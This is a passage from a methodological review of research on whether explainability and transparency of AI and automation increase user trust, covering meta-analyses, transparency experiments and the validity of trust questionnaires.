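The fixed-effect result suggests that the studies averaged about 390 participants. Atf and Lewis report a z statistic of 38.8, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. The estimate is 0.207 on the Fisher scale, so the standard error is 0.207/38.8, or 0.0053. In a fixed-effect analysis of correlations, the total number of participants (less three for each study) is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, which gives roughly 35,000, or about 390 per study. This figure is an inference from the published statistics, but it is consistent with the reported I² of 78%. With 390 people in a study, the sampling variance is about 0.0026, and the between-study variance is 0.009, so I² is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0026), or 78%.

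Samples of 390 are more typical of surveys than of laboratory experiments. *Examining the Nexus between Explainability of AI Systems and User's Trust* (Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies on the subject. Their median sample size was 143, and at least ten had fewer than 390 participants. But experiments can be that large too. In one, 410 people used a program that identified mushrooms, with or without explanations. A few very large surveys could also have raised the average to 390 even if most of the 90 studies were much smaller. So surveys probably supplied much of the data, but the average doesn't show how many of the 90 studies were surveys.

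Seven of the 13 studies that Morandini and colleagues describe measured trust with a single question. Branley-Bell and co-workers, for example, showed 70 people explanations of breast-cancer diagnoses and asked them one question about how well they understood the AI and another about how much they trusted it. The answers had a moderate positive correlation. Rainey and co-workers, studying the AI that UK radiographers use, asked for agreement with the statement "I understand how an AI system reaches its decisions" and for a rating of AI's trustworthiness from 0 to 10.

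Measures of trust and explainability sometimes overlap. Druce and co-workers asked eight questions about trust in a program that played a video game, including one on whether the person understood its goals, actions and output. Ewerz and co-workers counted transparency as one of four aspects of trust. This overlap would strengthen a correlation between those trust scores and ratings of explainability, because both would partly measure the same thing. Common-method variance also strengthens correlations, while random error in single questions weakens them, so a figure like 0.196 could be too high or too low.

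### What perceptions of explained news can show

Research on news recommendation shows how explainability can look like a cause of trust. Shin (2021), in *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, studied services that recommend articles by algorithm and separated explainability from "causability", the extent to which people can understand the explanations they get. Shin reported that explaining why the service recommended certain articles generated trust, while causability gave people emotional confidence.

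Telling a reader that an article appeared because of her "latent topic profile" is an explanation, but it may mean nothing to her. A designer who only checks that each recommendation comes with a reason would miss this problem.

Shin treats causability as an antecedent of explainability and relates both to trust. In this theory, people understand the explanation, so they find the system explainable and come to trust it. If users rate all three on one occasion, the data can't confirm that order. Suppose that causability correlates with explainability at 0.6, and explainability with trust at 0.5. If causability affects trust only through explainability, it should correlate with trust at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. But the correlation would also be 0.30 if people who already trust the service find it more explainable and therefore feel that they understand its explanations, so this result would support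 both orders.

The influence could plausibly run in the reverse direction, from trust to perceived explainability. Wanner and co-workers asked 204 people about six machine-learning algorithms. According to Morandini and colleagues' summary, the experiment showed that trustworthiness influenced how explainable people found an algorithm overall.

Shin and Chan-Olmsted (2023), in *User Perceptions and Trust of Explainable Machine Learning Fake News Detectors*, surveyed people about software that detects false news stories and explains its verdicts. They used regression to relate people's trust in the software, and their intention to use it, to characteristics of the people and the software. Unlike a plain correlation, regression can hold other measured factors constant, such as how competent people think the detector is, but not factors the survey left out. A survey about explainable detectors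 alone also has no comparison group whose detector gives no explanations. It can show which users trust the software more and which of their opinions about it go with trust, but measuring the effect of the explanations themselves requires an experiment.

### Discrepancies in the reported results

Atf and Lewis call the correlation of 0.196 "moderate" in their abstract and weak in the body of the paper. Under Cohen's rough labels, a correlation of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, so theirs falls between the two. "Weak" is the safer word, because a reader who sees only the abstract might assume a correlation of about 0.3, which would account for more than twice as much of the variance in trust.

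The paper also gives two values for several results. The pooled correlation is 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, and the upper confidence limit is 0.218 or 0.210. These differences are too small to affect any decision, but the two z statistics for the random-effects average, 17.1 and 7.68, are much further apart. Dividing 0.199 by the standard error of 0.012 gives about 17, so 17.1 agrees with the published confidence interval. A z of 7.68 would require a standard error of about 0.026 and an interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.24, more than twice as wide as the one Atf and Lewis give.

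The smaller z is probably a mistake, or a leftover from another version of the analysis. Even if it were right, the average would still be clearly positive, and the prediction interval would run from 0.00 to 0.37. The interval would barely change because nearly all of its width comes from differences between studies.

It is harder to say what went into the average. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies, yet 30 of their studies, a third of the total, used interviews or observation. Perhaps they left out only purely qualitative studies, since researchers often combine methods. Ewerz and co-workers, for instance, surveyed and interviewed their 20 participants. But an interview doesn't produce a correlation by itself, and if any of the 30 effects came from someone's interpretation of what participants said, it would not be comparable with a correlation between two ratings.

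Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias by eye, using a funnel plot, which graphs each study's result against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the average, and small ones should scatter widely on both sides. A gap where small studies with weak results should appear suggests that researchers or journals didn't publish them. People often disagree about whether a plot has such a gap, and it's harder to judge when the true correlations differ between studies as much as they do here.

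Comparing the random-effects and fixed-effect averages gives a rough check for inflated results in small studies. The random-effects average gives small studies more weight, so it should be higher if their results were inflated. It is slightly lower (0.196 against 0.204), which is mildly reassuring about small studies. The comparison does not test whether researchers measured several aspects of explainability and reported only those that correlated with trust, which can happen in a survey of any size.

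The most serious gap is that Atf and Lewis report no moderator analysis, which would test whether the correlation depends on the kind of study. They had enough data for one (90 studies) and a good reason to try it (an I² of 78%). They could have compared studies that varied the explanation with studies that asked people to rate it, accurate systems with inaccurate ones, or experts with the general public.

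Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the 90 studies were surveys with a true correlation of 0.29 and half were experiments with a true correlation of 0.10. The overall average would be 0.197 and τ² would be 0.010, almost exactly what Atf and Lewis found. Yet no study would have a true correlation near 0.2, and a designer estimating the effect of adding an explanation should expect 0.10. Yu found a gap of about this size between correlational studies and experiments on performance.

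Haag (2026) tested moderators in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of task performance, rather than trust, when an AI's advice comes with explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias showed larger effects. The same may or may not be true of trust, but an overall average would conceal such a pattern.

Two of Atf and Lewis's conclusions hold despite these problems. Explainability and trust are positively correlated on average, at about 0.2 whichever version of the figures is used, and the correlation varies considerably between studies. It is also reasonable to conclude that the correlation is seldom strong, since even the top of the prediction interval is below 0.4. The pooled result can't show that explainability raises trust, or how much trust a particular explanation would add.

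### Comparison with other reviews

Yu's is the closest pooled estimate for comparison.

| | Atf and Lewis | Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Explainability | Transparency (how apparent the AI's rules and logic are) |
| Search | Computer science, 2017 to 2024 | Seven databases, to April 2023 |
| Pooled correlation | 0.196 | 0.26, corrected for inconsistent questionnaires |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.174 to 0.218 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
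| Standard deviation of the true correlations | About 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Middle 80% of the true correlations | 0.08 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.51 |

The averages are closer than they look. If 0.196 is a plain average of observed correlations, and its questionnaires had a typical alpha of 0.88, Yu's correction would raise it to 0.22, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.25 that overlaps with Yu's. The two syntheses' search periods overlap by several years and they probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with separate data.

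True correlations vary about twice as much in Yu's synthesis as in Atf and Lewis's, and the correction accounts for only a little of the difference. Explainability may be a narrower topic than transparency, or studies in computer science may resemble each other more than studies drawn from seven databases. Without moderator results from Atf and Lewis, there is no way to choose between these explanations.

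Other reviewers have mostly described or counted results. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase and three no significant effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reported more favourable results, with explanations increasing clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments (73%). Seven assessments had mixed results, often depending on the type of explanation or the clinician's expertise, one found no significant effect and one found a decrease. The reviewers counted formal trust scales, technology acceptance questionnaires and plausibility ratings all as measures of trust.

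The 50% and 73% figures can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.196, because they are counts, which ignore how large each effect was. Counts also depend heavily on sample size. If the true correlation were exactly 0.196 in every study, a study with 60 participants would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. With 143 participants, the median in Morandini and colleagues' review, the chance would be about two in three, and with 390 it would be 97%. A reviewer who read mainly small studies would call the evidence mixed even if the true correlation never varied. This probably explains part of the contrast between Atf and Lewis's clearly positive average and the "mixed and inconclusive" findings that Visser and colleagues describe. Real variation between settings may explain the rest.

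In an earlier article, Atf and Lewis wrote that many studies had found that explanations left trust unchanged or lowered it. They suggested four possible reasons: people may already hold opposing views, the explanations may be too technical, they may look like attempts to manipulate, or people may distrust any explanation from an AI.

The explanation may also have revealed a real problem, which is the reason Lee and See's account would suggest. Visser and colleagues discuss this possibility and write that researchers tend to neglect how explanations can reveal problems and emphasise how they help people recognise correct predictions. Their example is the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, a popular method for showing which parts of an input most influenced a prediction. The paper demonstrated how an explanation could expose a decision made for the wrong reason, but it described the general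 benefit of explanations in terms of getting people to trust machine learning.

The one decrease in the medical-imaging review may be an example of this. Clinicians trusted the AI less because its explanations located the relevant part of the image poorly. Their lower trust was reasonable if the AI had relied on the wrong part of the image, but not if it had interpreted the image correctly and only the explanation method had failed.

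## Experiments that vary how much a system reveals

If people find a system explainable partly because they already trust it, a pooled correlation such as Atf and Lewis's overstates how much explanations increase trust. An experimenter can avoid this bias by setting how much the system reveals and randomly assigning who sees which version. Most such experiments concern automation that people supervise or take advice from, such as in drones, driverless cars and control rooms. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 of them and found that eight based their displays on the same model.

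### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the US Army Research Laboratory developed that model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* by adapting a theory of situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. In the theory, people first perceive the elements of a situation, then understand what they mean together, then predict what will happen next. Chen and colleagues divide the information a machine gives about itself in the same way. Their examples involve an operator in charge of several unmanned vehicles and software that plans their missions.

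| Level | What the system reveals | Example display |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | A dashed line on a map marks the proposed route and turns solid once the operator confirms it |
| 2. Reasoning | Why it proposes them, and the constraints it considered | Larger icons mark vehicles that could arrive sooner, and an icon's opacity marks how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task |
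| 3. Projected outcomes | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Wide margins around a projected path mark uncertainty about how the plan will go |

The icons let the operator see at a glance why the software passed over the nearest vehicle. For the radiologist's classifier, the three levels would roughly correspond to the mark on the film, a heat map and the probability that the mark is wrong.

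Chen and colleagues don't require displays to add the levels in order. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. But van de Merwe and colleagues found that all 17 experiments added information cumulatively. This design can show what happens when a display adds reasons to a plan, but it can't show whether people responded to the reasons or just to seeing more information. The levels also overlap. Chen and colleagues list past performance under both reasoning and projected outcomes, so two teams could follow the model and still assign the same display to different levels.

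Chen and colleagues write that, under the model, "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", because someone who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They expect transparency to lead operators to accept more of the system's good suggestions and override more of its bad ones. They also expect a drawback, because each addition to the screen gives operators more to read.

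### Pooled effects on trust, reliance and errors

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency to Enhance Models of Human Performance* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) is the largest synthesis of these experiments. It covers 81 studies, according to *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023). Sargent and colleagues counted several kinds of display as transparency, including the raw data behind the automation's advice, its confidence in that advice and instructions on how its algorithm works. They also separated routine work from recovery after the automation fails.

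Short (2026) gives their main results in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a thesis that Wickens co-advised. Dependence means reliance.

| Outcome | All tasks | Routine tasks | Failure recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Short reports these numbers as effect sizes but doesn't name the statistic. Two of them fall outside −1 to 1, so they can't be correlations and are probably standardised mean differences. If so, an effect of 0.81 means that the average person who sees the more transparent version trusts the system more than about 79% of those who see the less transparent one. It converts to a correlation of about 0.38, nearly twice the 0.196 that Atf and Lewis found for explainability.

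*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that transparency brought a medium-sized gain in speed and better situation awareness, apparently without raising perceived workload.

If each overall figure is a weighted average of the two beside it, experiments on automation failure supplied a little over a fifth of the weight for trust, a third for dependence and only a twentieth for errors, so there is little evidence about errors when automation fails. The large fall in errors therefore comes almost entirely from routine work, when the automation works correctly.

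In routine work, transparency raised trust by 0.72 but dependence by only 0.22, so trust scores alone would lead a designer to overestimate the change in how people used the system. The 0.92 rise in dependence after failures is harder to interpret, because relying more on a system that has just failed helps only if the user knows which of its outputs are still reliable. Errors fell by 0.44 in such cases, which suggests that people mostly relied on the system sensibly, though the two figures may come from different studies.

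If the true effects on trust had a standard deviation of 0.5 around the mean of 0.81, transparency would still lower trust in about one setting in twenty.

### Ten studies without a clear benefit

Rajabiyazdi conducted a stricter meta-analysis for a doctorate at the University of Toronto. To qualify, an experiment had to assign people at random, put them in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and vary how much information about the automation they received. It also had to test the effect of disclosing one, two, or more than two additional types of information. For example, an experiment that showed one group the automation's status and another its status and reasoning would measure the effect of adding one type, the reasoning.

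Forty-six experiments qualified. Thirty of them measured task performance and 38 measured trust, but sorting them into like-for-like comparisons left few in each group. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from one such group of ten that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. Rajabiyazdi also split the ten by the number of tasks participants did at once and by the skill the work required. This produced one group of eight studies and two groups of one, far too few to establish where transparency helps.

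"Could not conclude" is weaker than "found no effect", and ten studies can easily miss a moderate benefit. For example, the true effects might average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and each study might have a standard error of 0.35. If ten such studies had an observed average of 0.40, the confidence interval would run from −0.10 to 0.90, which includes zero. With 81 studies and the same observed average, it would run from 0.25 to 0.55.

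The number of studies isn't the whole explanation. The average effect was probably also smaller in the experiments that Rajabiyazdi selected. If transparency had improved performance in those experiments by about 0.99, the improvement that Sargent and colleagues' error figure suggests, the same ten studies would typically give an interval from about 0.5 to 1.5, clearly above zero. For an interval around 0.99 to reach zero, the true effects would need a standard deviation of more than 1.3.

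The disagreement is about performance. Rajabiyazdi had not yet pooled the 38 experiments on trust, so that work neither supports nor contradicts the 0.81 figure.

### Why the syntheses may differ

The choice of comparisons is one likely reason the two teams' averages differ. Rajabiyazdi found no stated basis for the comparisons in Sargent and colleagues' synthesis. Comparing a bare recommendation with a screen that shows a plan, reasons and forecasts should produce a larger effect than comparing two screens that differ by one item. An average that includes many comparisons of the first kind will therefore be higher than one that includes only the second, even if both teams calculate correctly.

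The conversion of results to a common scale can matter as much. In many of these experiments, each person uses every version of the display, and researchers report a test statistic for the change within people. If n people use two versions, then

d (within people) = t / √n

d (comparable with separate groups) = t / √n × √[2(1 − r)]

where t is the test statistic and r is the correlation between a person's scores with the two versions. Take 24 people and a t of 3.5. The within-person figure is 0.71. If r is 0.8, the comparable figure is 0.45. An analyst who mistook the 24 for two separate groups of 12 would calculate 1.43. One experiment can thus enter a meta-analysis as a medium effect or a very large one. Rajabiyazdi took account of each study's design when calculating d from the published F statistics (for two conditions, F is t squared), but few experimenters report r, so analysts often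 have to assume it.

Missing results could push the averages up further. Experimenters who find no effect sometimes report only that the result was "not significant", which gives a meta-analyst nothing to convert into an effect size. Rajabiyazdi lists incomplete and selective reporting as limitations and had not yet checked for publication bias. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the statistics in the 17 studies they reviewed so uneven that they didn't calculate averages.

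They compared the results in words instead, after narrowing 1,575 papers to experiments in safety-critical fields that measured situation awareness, workload or performance. They did not require studies to measure trust. Each of the nine studies that measured situation awareness reported an improvement, no effect, or a mixture of the two. Only two studies reported higher workload. No study reported that transparency made people worse at judging whether to accept the automation's proposals, though several found no improvement.

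Van de Merwe and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on the task. It was clearest when participants responded to proposals or supervised automation that they could override, and uncertain when they only monitored the system. A synthesis with more monitoring tasks would therefore tend to find less benefit. Any such pattern is tentative, though, because the studies were small, with samples of 10 to 176 people. Twelve of the 17 studies recruited students or other people with no expertise in the job.

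### When an explanation protects trust

A positive effect in these averages does not necessarily mean that anyone's trust rose. Kox and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, put 82 people in a virtual military mission with a robot that left its planned path. The study randomly assigned whether the robot explained the change and whether the new route turned out better or worse than the plan. Trust fell among people who got no explanation and stayed stable among those who got one. Comparing the two groups after the deviation would therefore show a positive effect of transparency, even though the explanation only kept trust from falling.

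Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, reported a similar pattern, but only up to a point. Students in an online course marked each other's work, an algorithm turned the marks into grades, and Kizilcec varied how much students learned about the process. Those who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they saw an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Giving them still more information lowered their trust again. The level of transparency did not affect trust among students whose grades met their expectations.

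The average effect in such an experiment depends on how many people get a disappointing result from the system. If an explanation raises trust by 0.6 standard deviations among students who get an unwelcome grade and has no effect on the rest, the average gain is 0.12 when a fifth of students get such a grade and 0.30 when half do. Neither average matches the effect in either group. A researcher who compared only "no explanation" with "full detail" might find no gain at all.

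The starting level of transparency may also affect whether adding more raises trust. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024) compared low transparency with high in a task where people managed uninhabited vehicles with automated advice. High transparency raised trust, improved accuracy and lowered workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff et al., 2024) compared medium transparency with high in a similar task. High transparency again helped people use the advice more accurately and with less effort, but their trust did not change. Perhaps medium transparency had already given people the information their trust depended on.

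### When more information doesn't raise trust

The kind of information a system reveals may matter more than the amount. Pharmer and colleagues had people steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that recommended which way to turn and was right 87.5% of the time. In one experiment, half the participants also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. This did not improve trust, reliance or performance, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Tatasciore and colleagues likewise found that confidence information did not make people's use of automation more accurate.

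In another of their experiments, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand which factors the aid considered, including the navigation rules the students had just learned. These students followed the aid more often than participants in an earlier study. The disclosure may not explain the difference, because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies and the aid's algorithm had also changed to take account of the rules. The students may have followed the aid more because its advice now agreed with what they had learned.

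In two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, Short had people use an automated snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school. The forecast was 70% or 90% reliable, and some participants also saw the raw data behind it. In the first experiment, the forecast erred because weather is hard to predict, so it matched the data even when it was wrong. In the second, it erred because the algorithm had miscalculated, and an attentive user could have noticed that the forecast didn't match the data. People reported high trust in the forecasts with or without the data. Their trust may have been hard to change because most people consult weather forecasts all their lives.

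Some of the least favourable results come from expert operators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the participants were licensed operators. In two of the experiments, the more transparent displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, partly through indicators next to those components. With these displays, operators found the task less complex, responded faster and achieved more of their goals. In the third experiment, an automated agent controlled the whole plant, and separate screens showed its activities. Transparency didn't improve situation awareness or workload, and operators became worse at noticing deviations in the plant.

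Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate screens distracted them. Rajabiyazdi nevertheless summarises Skraaning and Jamieson's results as showing calibrated trust but worse performance as the automation became more capable. Operators can apparently trust an agent appropriately and still miss things because reading about it takes up their attention.

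Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found a similar drawback among 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four simulated cockpit tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. Software could take over a task when it estimated that the workload was too high. In a 2 × 2 design, the study varied for each aviator whether the displays showed the software's state and reasons, and whether the software asked before taking over.

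In an experiment by Vogl and colleagues, transparent displays raised aviators' workload (p = 0.002), though the team had predicted the opposite. The aviators also understood the situation better without these displays. Transparency did not significantly affect trust (p = 0.098), but aviators trusted the software more when it asked before taking over (p = 0.002). Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the software's reasoning only on request.

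The result for trust doesn't rule out a useful effect, because with 24 people each trying both displays, a true difference must be about 0.6 standard deviations of the within-person change to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Vogl and colleagues measured trust by reliance and where the aviators looked, as well as by questionnaire, so their overall result for trust is partly about behaviour.

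Transparency doesn't have to increase workload. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the lower workload in their experiment to icons and graphics, whereas other researchers had mostly used text. A designer who reads that transparency "increases workload" or "has no effect on trust" needs to know what was on the screen and what else the user had to do.

### Opposing effects within one result

A small average effect can also result from two large effects that offset each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees' Trust*, Liangru Yu and Yi Li (2022) asked 235 people with work experience to read a scenario in which an AI made decisions at work, either transparently or not. In their analysis, people perceived the transparent AI as more open. This perception led them to find the AI more effective, which raised their trust, but also made them more uncomfortable with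 it, which lowered their trust.

Researchers estimate such paths by multiplying the coefficients along each one and adding the products:

indirect effect = a × (b₁c₁ + b₂c₂)

Here a is the effect of the scenario on perceived transparency, b₁ and b₂ are the links from perceived transparency to effectiveness and discomfort, and c₁ and c₂ are their respective links to trust. Suppose, as an invented example, that a is 0.8, b₁ is 0.5, c₁ is 0.6, b₂ is 0.2 and c₂ is −0.4. The indirect effect is then 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.08), or about 0.18. If the discomfort path is stronger, with b₂ at 0.6 and c₂ at −0.5, the two paths cancel and the indirect effect is zero, even though transparency has changed how people feel about the AI.

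This could help explain why experiments disagree, but the evidence for the separate paths is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Liangru Yu and Li assigned the scenarios at random, but they could only measure how effective or uncomfortable participants found the AI. The links between those perceptions and trust are therefore correlations between ratings from the same people, and they are as ambiguous as such correlations in surveys.

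### Random assignment with trust as a rating

Random assignment keeps mood, existing trust and rating habits from determining which display a person sees. This is the main advantage of the experiments over the surveys that supply much of the data for Atf and Lewis's average. It also makes Kox and colleagues' finding good evidence that the robot's explanation kept trust from falling in that mission.

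However, an experiment identifies the effect of the whole display. A screen that gives reasons is also fuller and may look more professional, and Lee and See's examples of pictures and photographs show that appearance alone can raise trust. To test whether the reasons themselves matter, an experimenter would have to compare that screen with an equally detailed one that reveals nothing useful. The cumulative designs that van de Merwe and colleagues describe don't include that comparison.

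Questionnaire answers can also reflect what participants think the experimenter wants. Someone who uses a plain display and then a detailed one can easily guess the study's purpose and rate the detailed one higher to be helpful. Assigning each person to a single display makes the purpose harder to guess. Error rates are less prone to this bias, since wanting to please the experimenter doesn't make a difficult decision easier.

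Even a genuine rise in trust could be misplaced. Kox and colleagues' participants may have been right to keep trusting a robot that explained itself, but a robot with a bad reason for leaving its path could also give a fluent explanation. Some experimenters have therefore varied both reliability and transparency in the same study. If transparency helps people judge a system, it should widen the gap in trust between a reliable version and an unreliable one.

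Short describes four experiments that varied both transparency and reliability, and their results conflict on whether transparency changes the gap in trust between more and less reliable automation. Kaltenbach and Dolgov used a coffee-manufacturing task with automation that was 65% or 95% reliable, and found that transparency widened the gap. Hussein and co-workers, with 70% and 90% reliability, found that it raised trust without changing the gap. Wright and colleagues, with 67% and 100%, also found no change in the gap. Gegoff and colleagues, with 65% and 90%, found that transparency narrowed the gap, so trust fell less when the automation was less reliable. These experiments compare systems, and a person can trust the better system more and still follow its wrong answers. To test for that, researchers need to record what people do when a particular piece of advice is wrong, as Wright and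 colleagues did in separate work on complacency.

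## Trust questionnaires and their effect on the estimate

Even when people are randomly assigned to a display, they report their trust on a questionnaire, which can itself influence the result. In the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled in 2011, people nearly always rated their trust just once, after the interaction. Hancock and colleagues recommended adding measures that psychologists use for trust between people, such as games in which players decide how much to invest in a partner. They pointed out that what people report doesn't always match what they do.

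Ten years later, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) still described a questionnaire at the end of the experiment as the usual method. In its experiment, 75 people did a memory test with an automated aid and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. Unlike a single rating at the end, repeated ratings can show how trust rises and falls with the aid's successes and errors.

### How researchers ask about trust

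*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Many researchers write their own. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) covered 23 studies and found that 16 used surveys. In 12 of those, the researchers wrote all the questions themselves, although one of the 12 used them only to collect background information and another only to ask which design people preferred. The other four used an existing questionnaire, two of them alongside new questions.

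A home-made questionnaire may be perfectly sensible, but a meta-analyst can't tell whether it measures the same thing as the next one.

*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies. It included only journal articles that measured trust with more than one question, so these studies should be better than average. Even so, 13 gave no clear definition of trust. Another 13 started from Mayer and co-workers' definition of trust between people, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. All but two of the 45 asked about qualities such as competence or reliability, and 24 asked about more emotional ones, such as benevolence or care.

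The 45 studies also differed in what people had in mind when they answered. In 14 studies, people recalled systems they had used. In 13, they did a task with a system. Nine studies gave them a written scenario to imagine, and nine asked about AI in general. An average across these studies would combine people's opinions of a system they had just used with their opinions of AI in general. Eleven of the studies examined transparency, explanations or information about performance.

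*Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) covers 173 experiments on trust in automation, robots and computers, which used 62 different questionnaires. A third of the experiments used questions the researchers wrote themselves, and about one in eight used a single question. Nearly half used one of 12 popular questionnaires, and the most popular, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, appeared in 22%.

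### Three widely used scales

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published their trust scale in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Madsen and Gregor published a longer questionnaire the same year, which measures trust in computers that help people make decisions. Körber published a questionnaire on trust in automation in 2018.

| Scale | What it asks about | Sample statements |
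|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | Deception, suspicion, harm, confidence, integrity, reliability, familiarity | "The system is deceptive"; "I am confident in the system" |
| Madsen and Gregor | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, personal attachment | "It is easy to follow what the system does" |
| Körber | Reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, general readiness to trust machines, trust in this system | "I was able to understand why things happened"; "I can rely on the system" |

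Jian and colleagues built their questionnaire from words that people associate with trust, rather than from a theory of trust. They reduced 176 words to 30 and grouped those by how closely their meanings seemed related, using data from 30 students. They did this separately for trust between people and trust in machines. According to Razin and Feigh, the final statements follow the groups for trust between people. The groups for machines would have given a different scale, with "The system is loyal" in place of "The system is reliable". Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, add that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements.

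Madsen and Gregor tested 25 statements on 75 people, about three people per statement. They used factor analysis, which sorts statements into groups (factors) according to how strongly the answers correlate. The analysis produced five groups, but they differed from the five Madsen and Gregor had planned. Reliability and technical competence were the weakest, although they are perhaps the two most important topics for a trust scale to cover.

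Körber's questionnaire did better, and Razin and Feigh rate its consistency and validity as good. However, the analysis supported only four of its five factors, because most of the statements about understanding merged with those about the developers' intentions. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives the questionnaire a quality rating of 62%. The database's reviewers judged that the final statements don't capture Körber's definition of trust, which centres on willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does.

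### How well researchers have tested the questionnaires

Of the 62 questionnaires in Razin and Feigh's review, 24% had no published test of consistency or validity, and another 24% had only a Cronbach's alpha. Adding statements or wording them alike can easily produce a high alpha, which does not show that the statements measure trust. Only 17% of the questionnaires that treat trust as a single quantity had any evidence on both consistency and validity, compared with 54% of those that divide it into several factors.

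Razin and Feigh consider McKnight and colleagues' questionnaire on trust in a specific technology the strongest of the 12 popular questionnaires, but only about 5% of the experiments used it, compared with 22% for the Jian scale.

Scharowski and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the Jian scale for AI. They showed each of 1,485 people in the United States two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In each pair, one system behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and the bad one said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

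People's ratings distinguished the good systems from the bad. On the seven positive statements, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 and the bad one 2.00, a difference of about 2.0 standard deviations. The good car averaged 4.10 and the bad one 2.06, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. The scale therefore responds to how a system behaves, but the bad systems were so bad that almost any question about trust would have told them apart from the good ones. The result doesn't show that the scale can distinguish a classifier that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80%.

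Scharowski and colleagues also tested whether all 12 statements measure one thing, as Jian and colleagues had assumed, or whether trust and distrust are separate. They compared how well a one-factor model and a two-factor model reproduced the correlations between people's answers. The two-factor model fit better but still failed one of the usual criteria. On an index of fit that should be at least 0.95, it scored 0.952 and the one-factor model 0.887. On an index of misfit that should be below 0.06, it scored 0.103 and the one-factor model 0.157. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found −0.95 or stronger.

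Much of the −0.70 correlation between trust and distrust comes from the contrast between good and bad videos, which pushed the two in opposite directions. Among people who saw equally good or equally bad systems, the correlation was weaker still, at about −0.47 by a rough calculation from the published results. Most studies of transparency resemble this second case, since everyone in them uses much the same system.

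The two factors may also result from how the statements are worded. All the distrust statements are worded negatively and all the trust statements positively. People sometimes misread or skip over negative statements, which alone can split the statements into two groups. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that theory also supports the distinction. Someone may reasonably trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust the scientific references it provides. Razin and Feigh advise caution with any factors that differ only in being positive or negative. It is still unclear whether the two factors reflect the wording or a real difference between trust and distrust.

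The answer matters for transparency. Suppose that a note about the classifier's weakness on bedside films raises radiologists' ratings by 0.30 points on each of the seven trust statements and by 0.42 points on each of the five distrust statements. A researcher who reverses the distrust ratings and averages all 12 gets

(7 × 0.30 − 5 × 0.42) / 12 = 0

and concludes that the note had no effect. Two separate scores would show that the radiologists had become both more trusting and more wary, which may be exactly what the hospital wanted. Yet only 6% of papers on people's interaction with AI measure distrust, according to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite.

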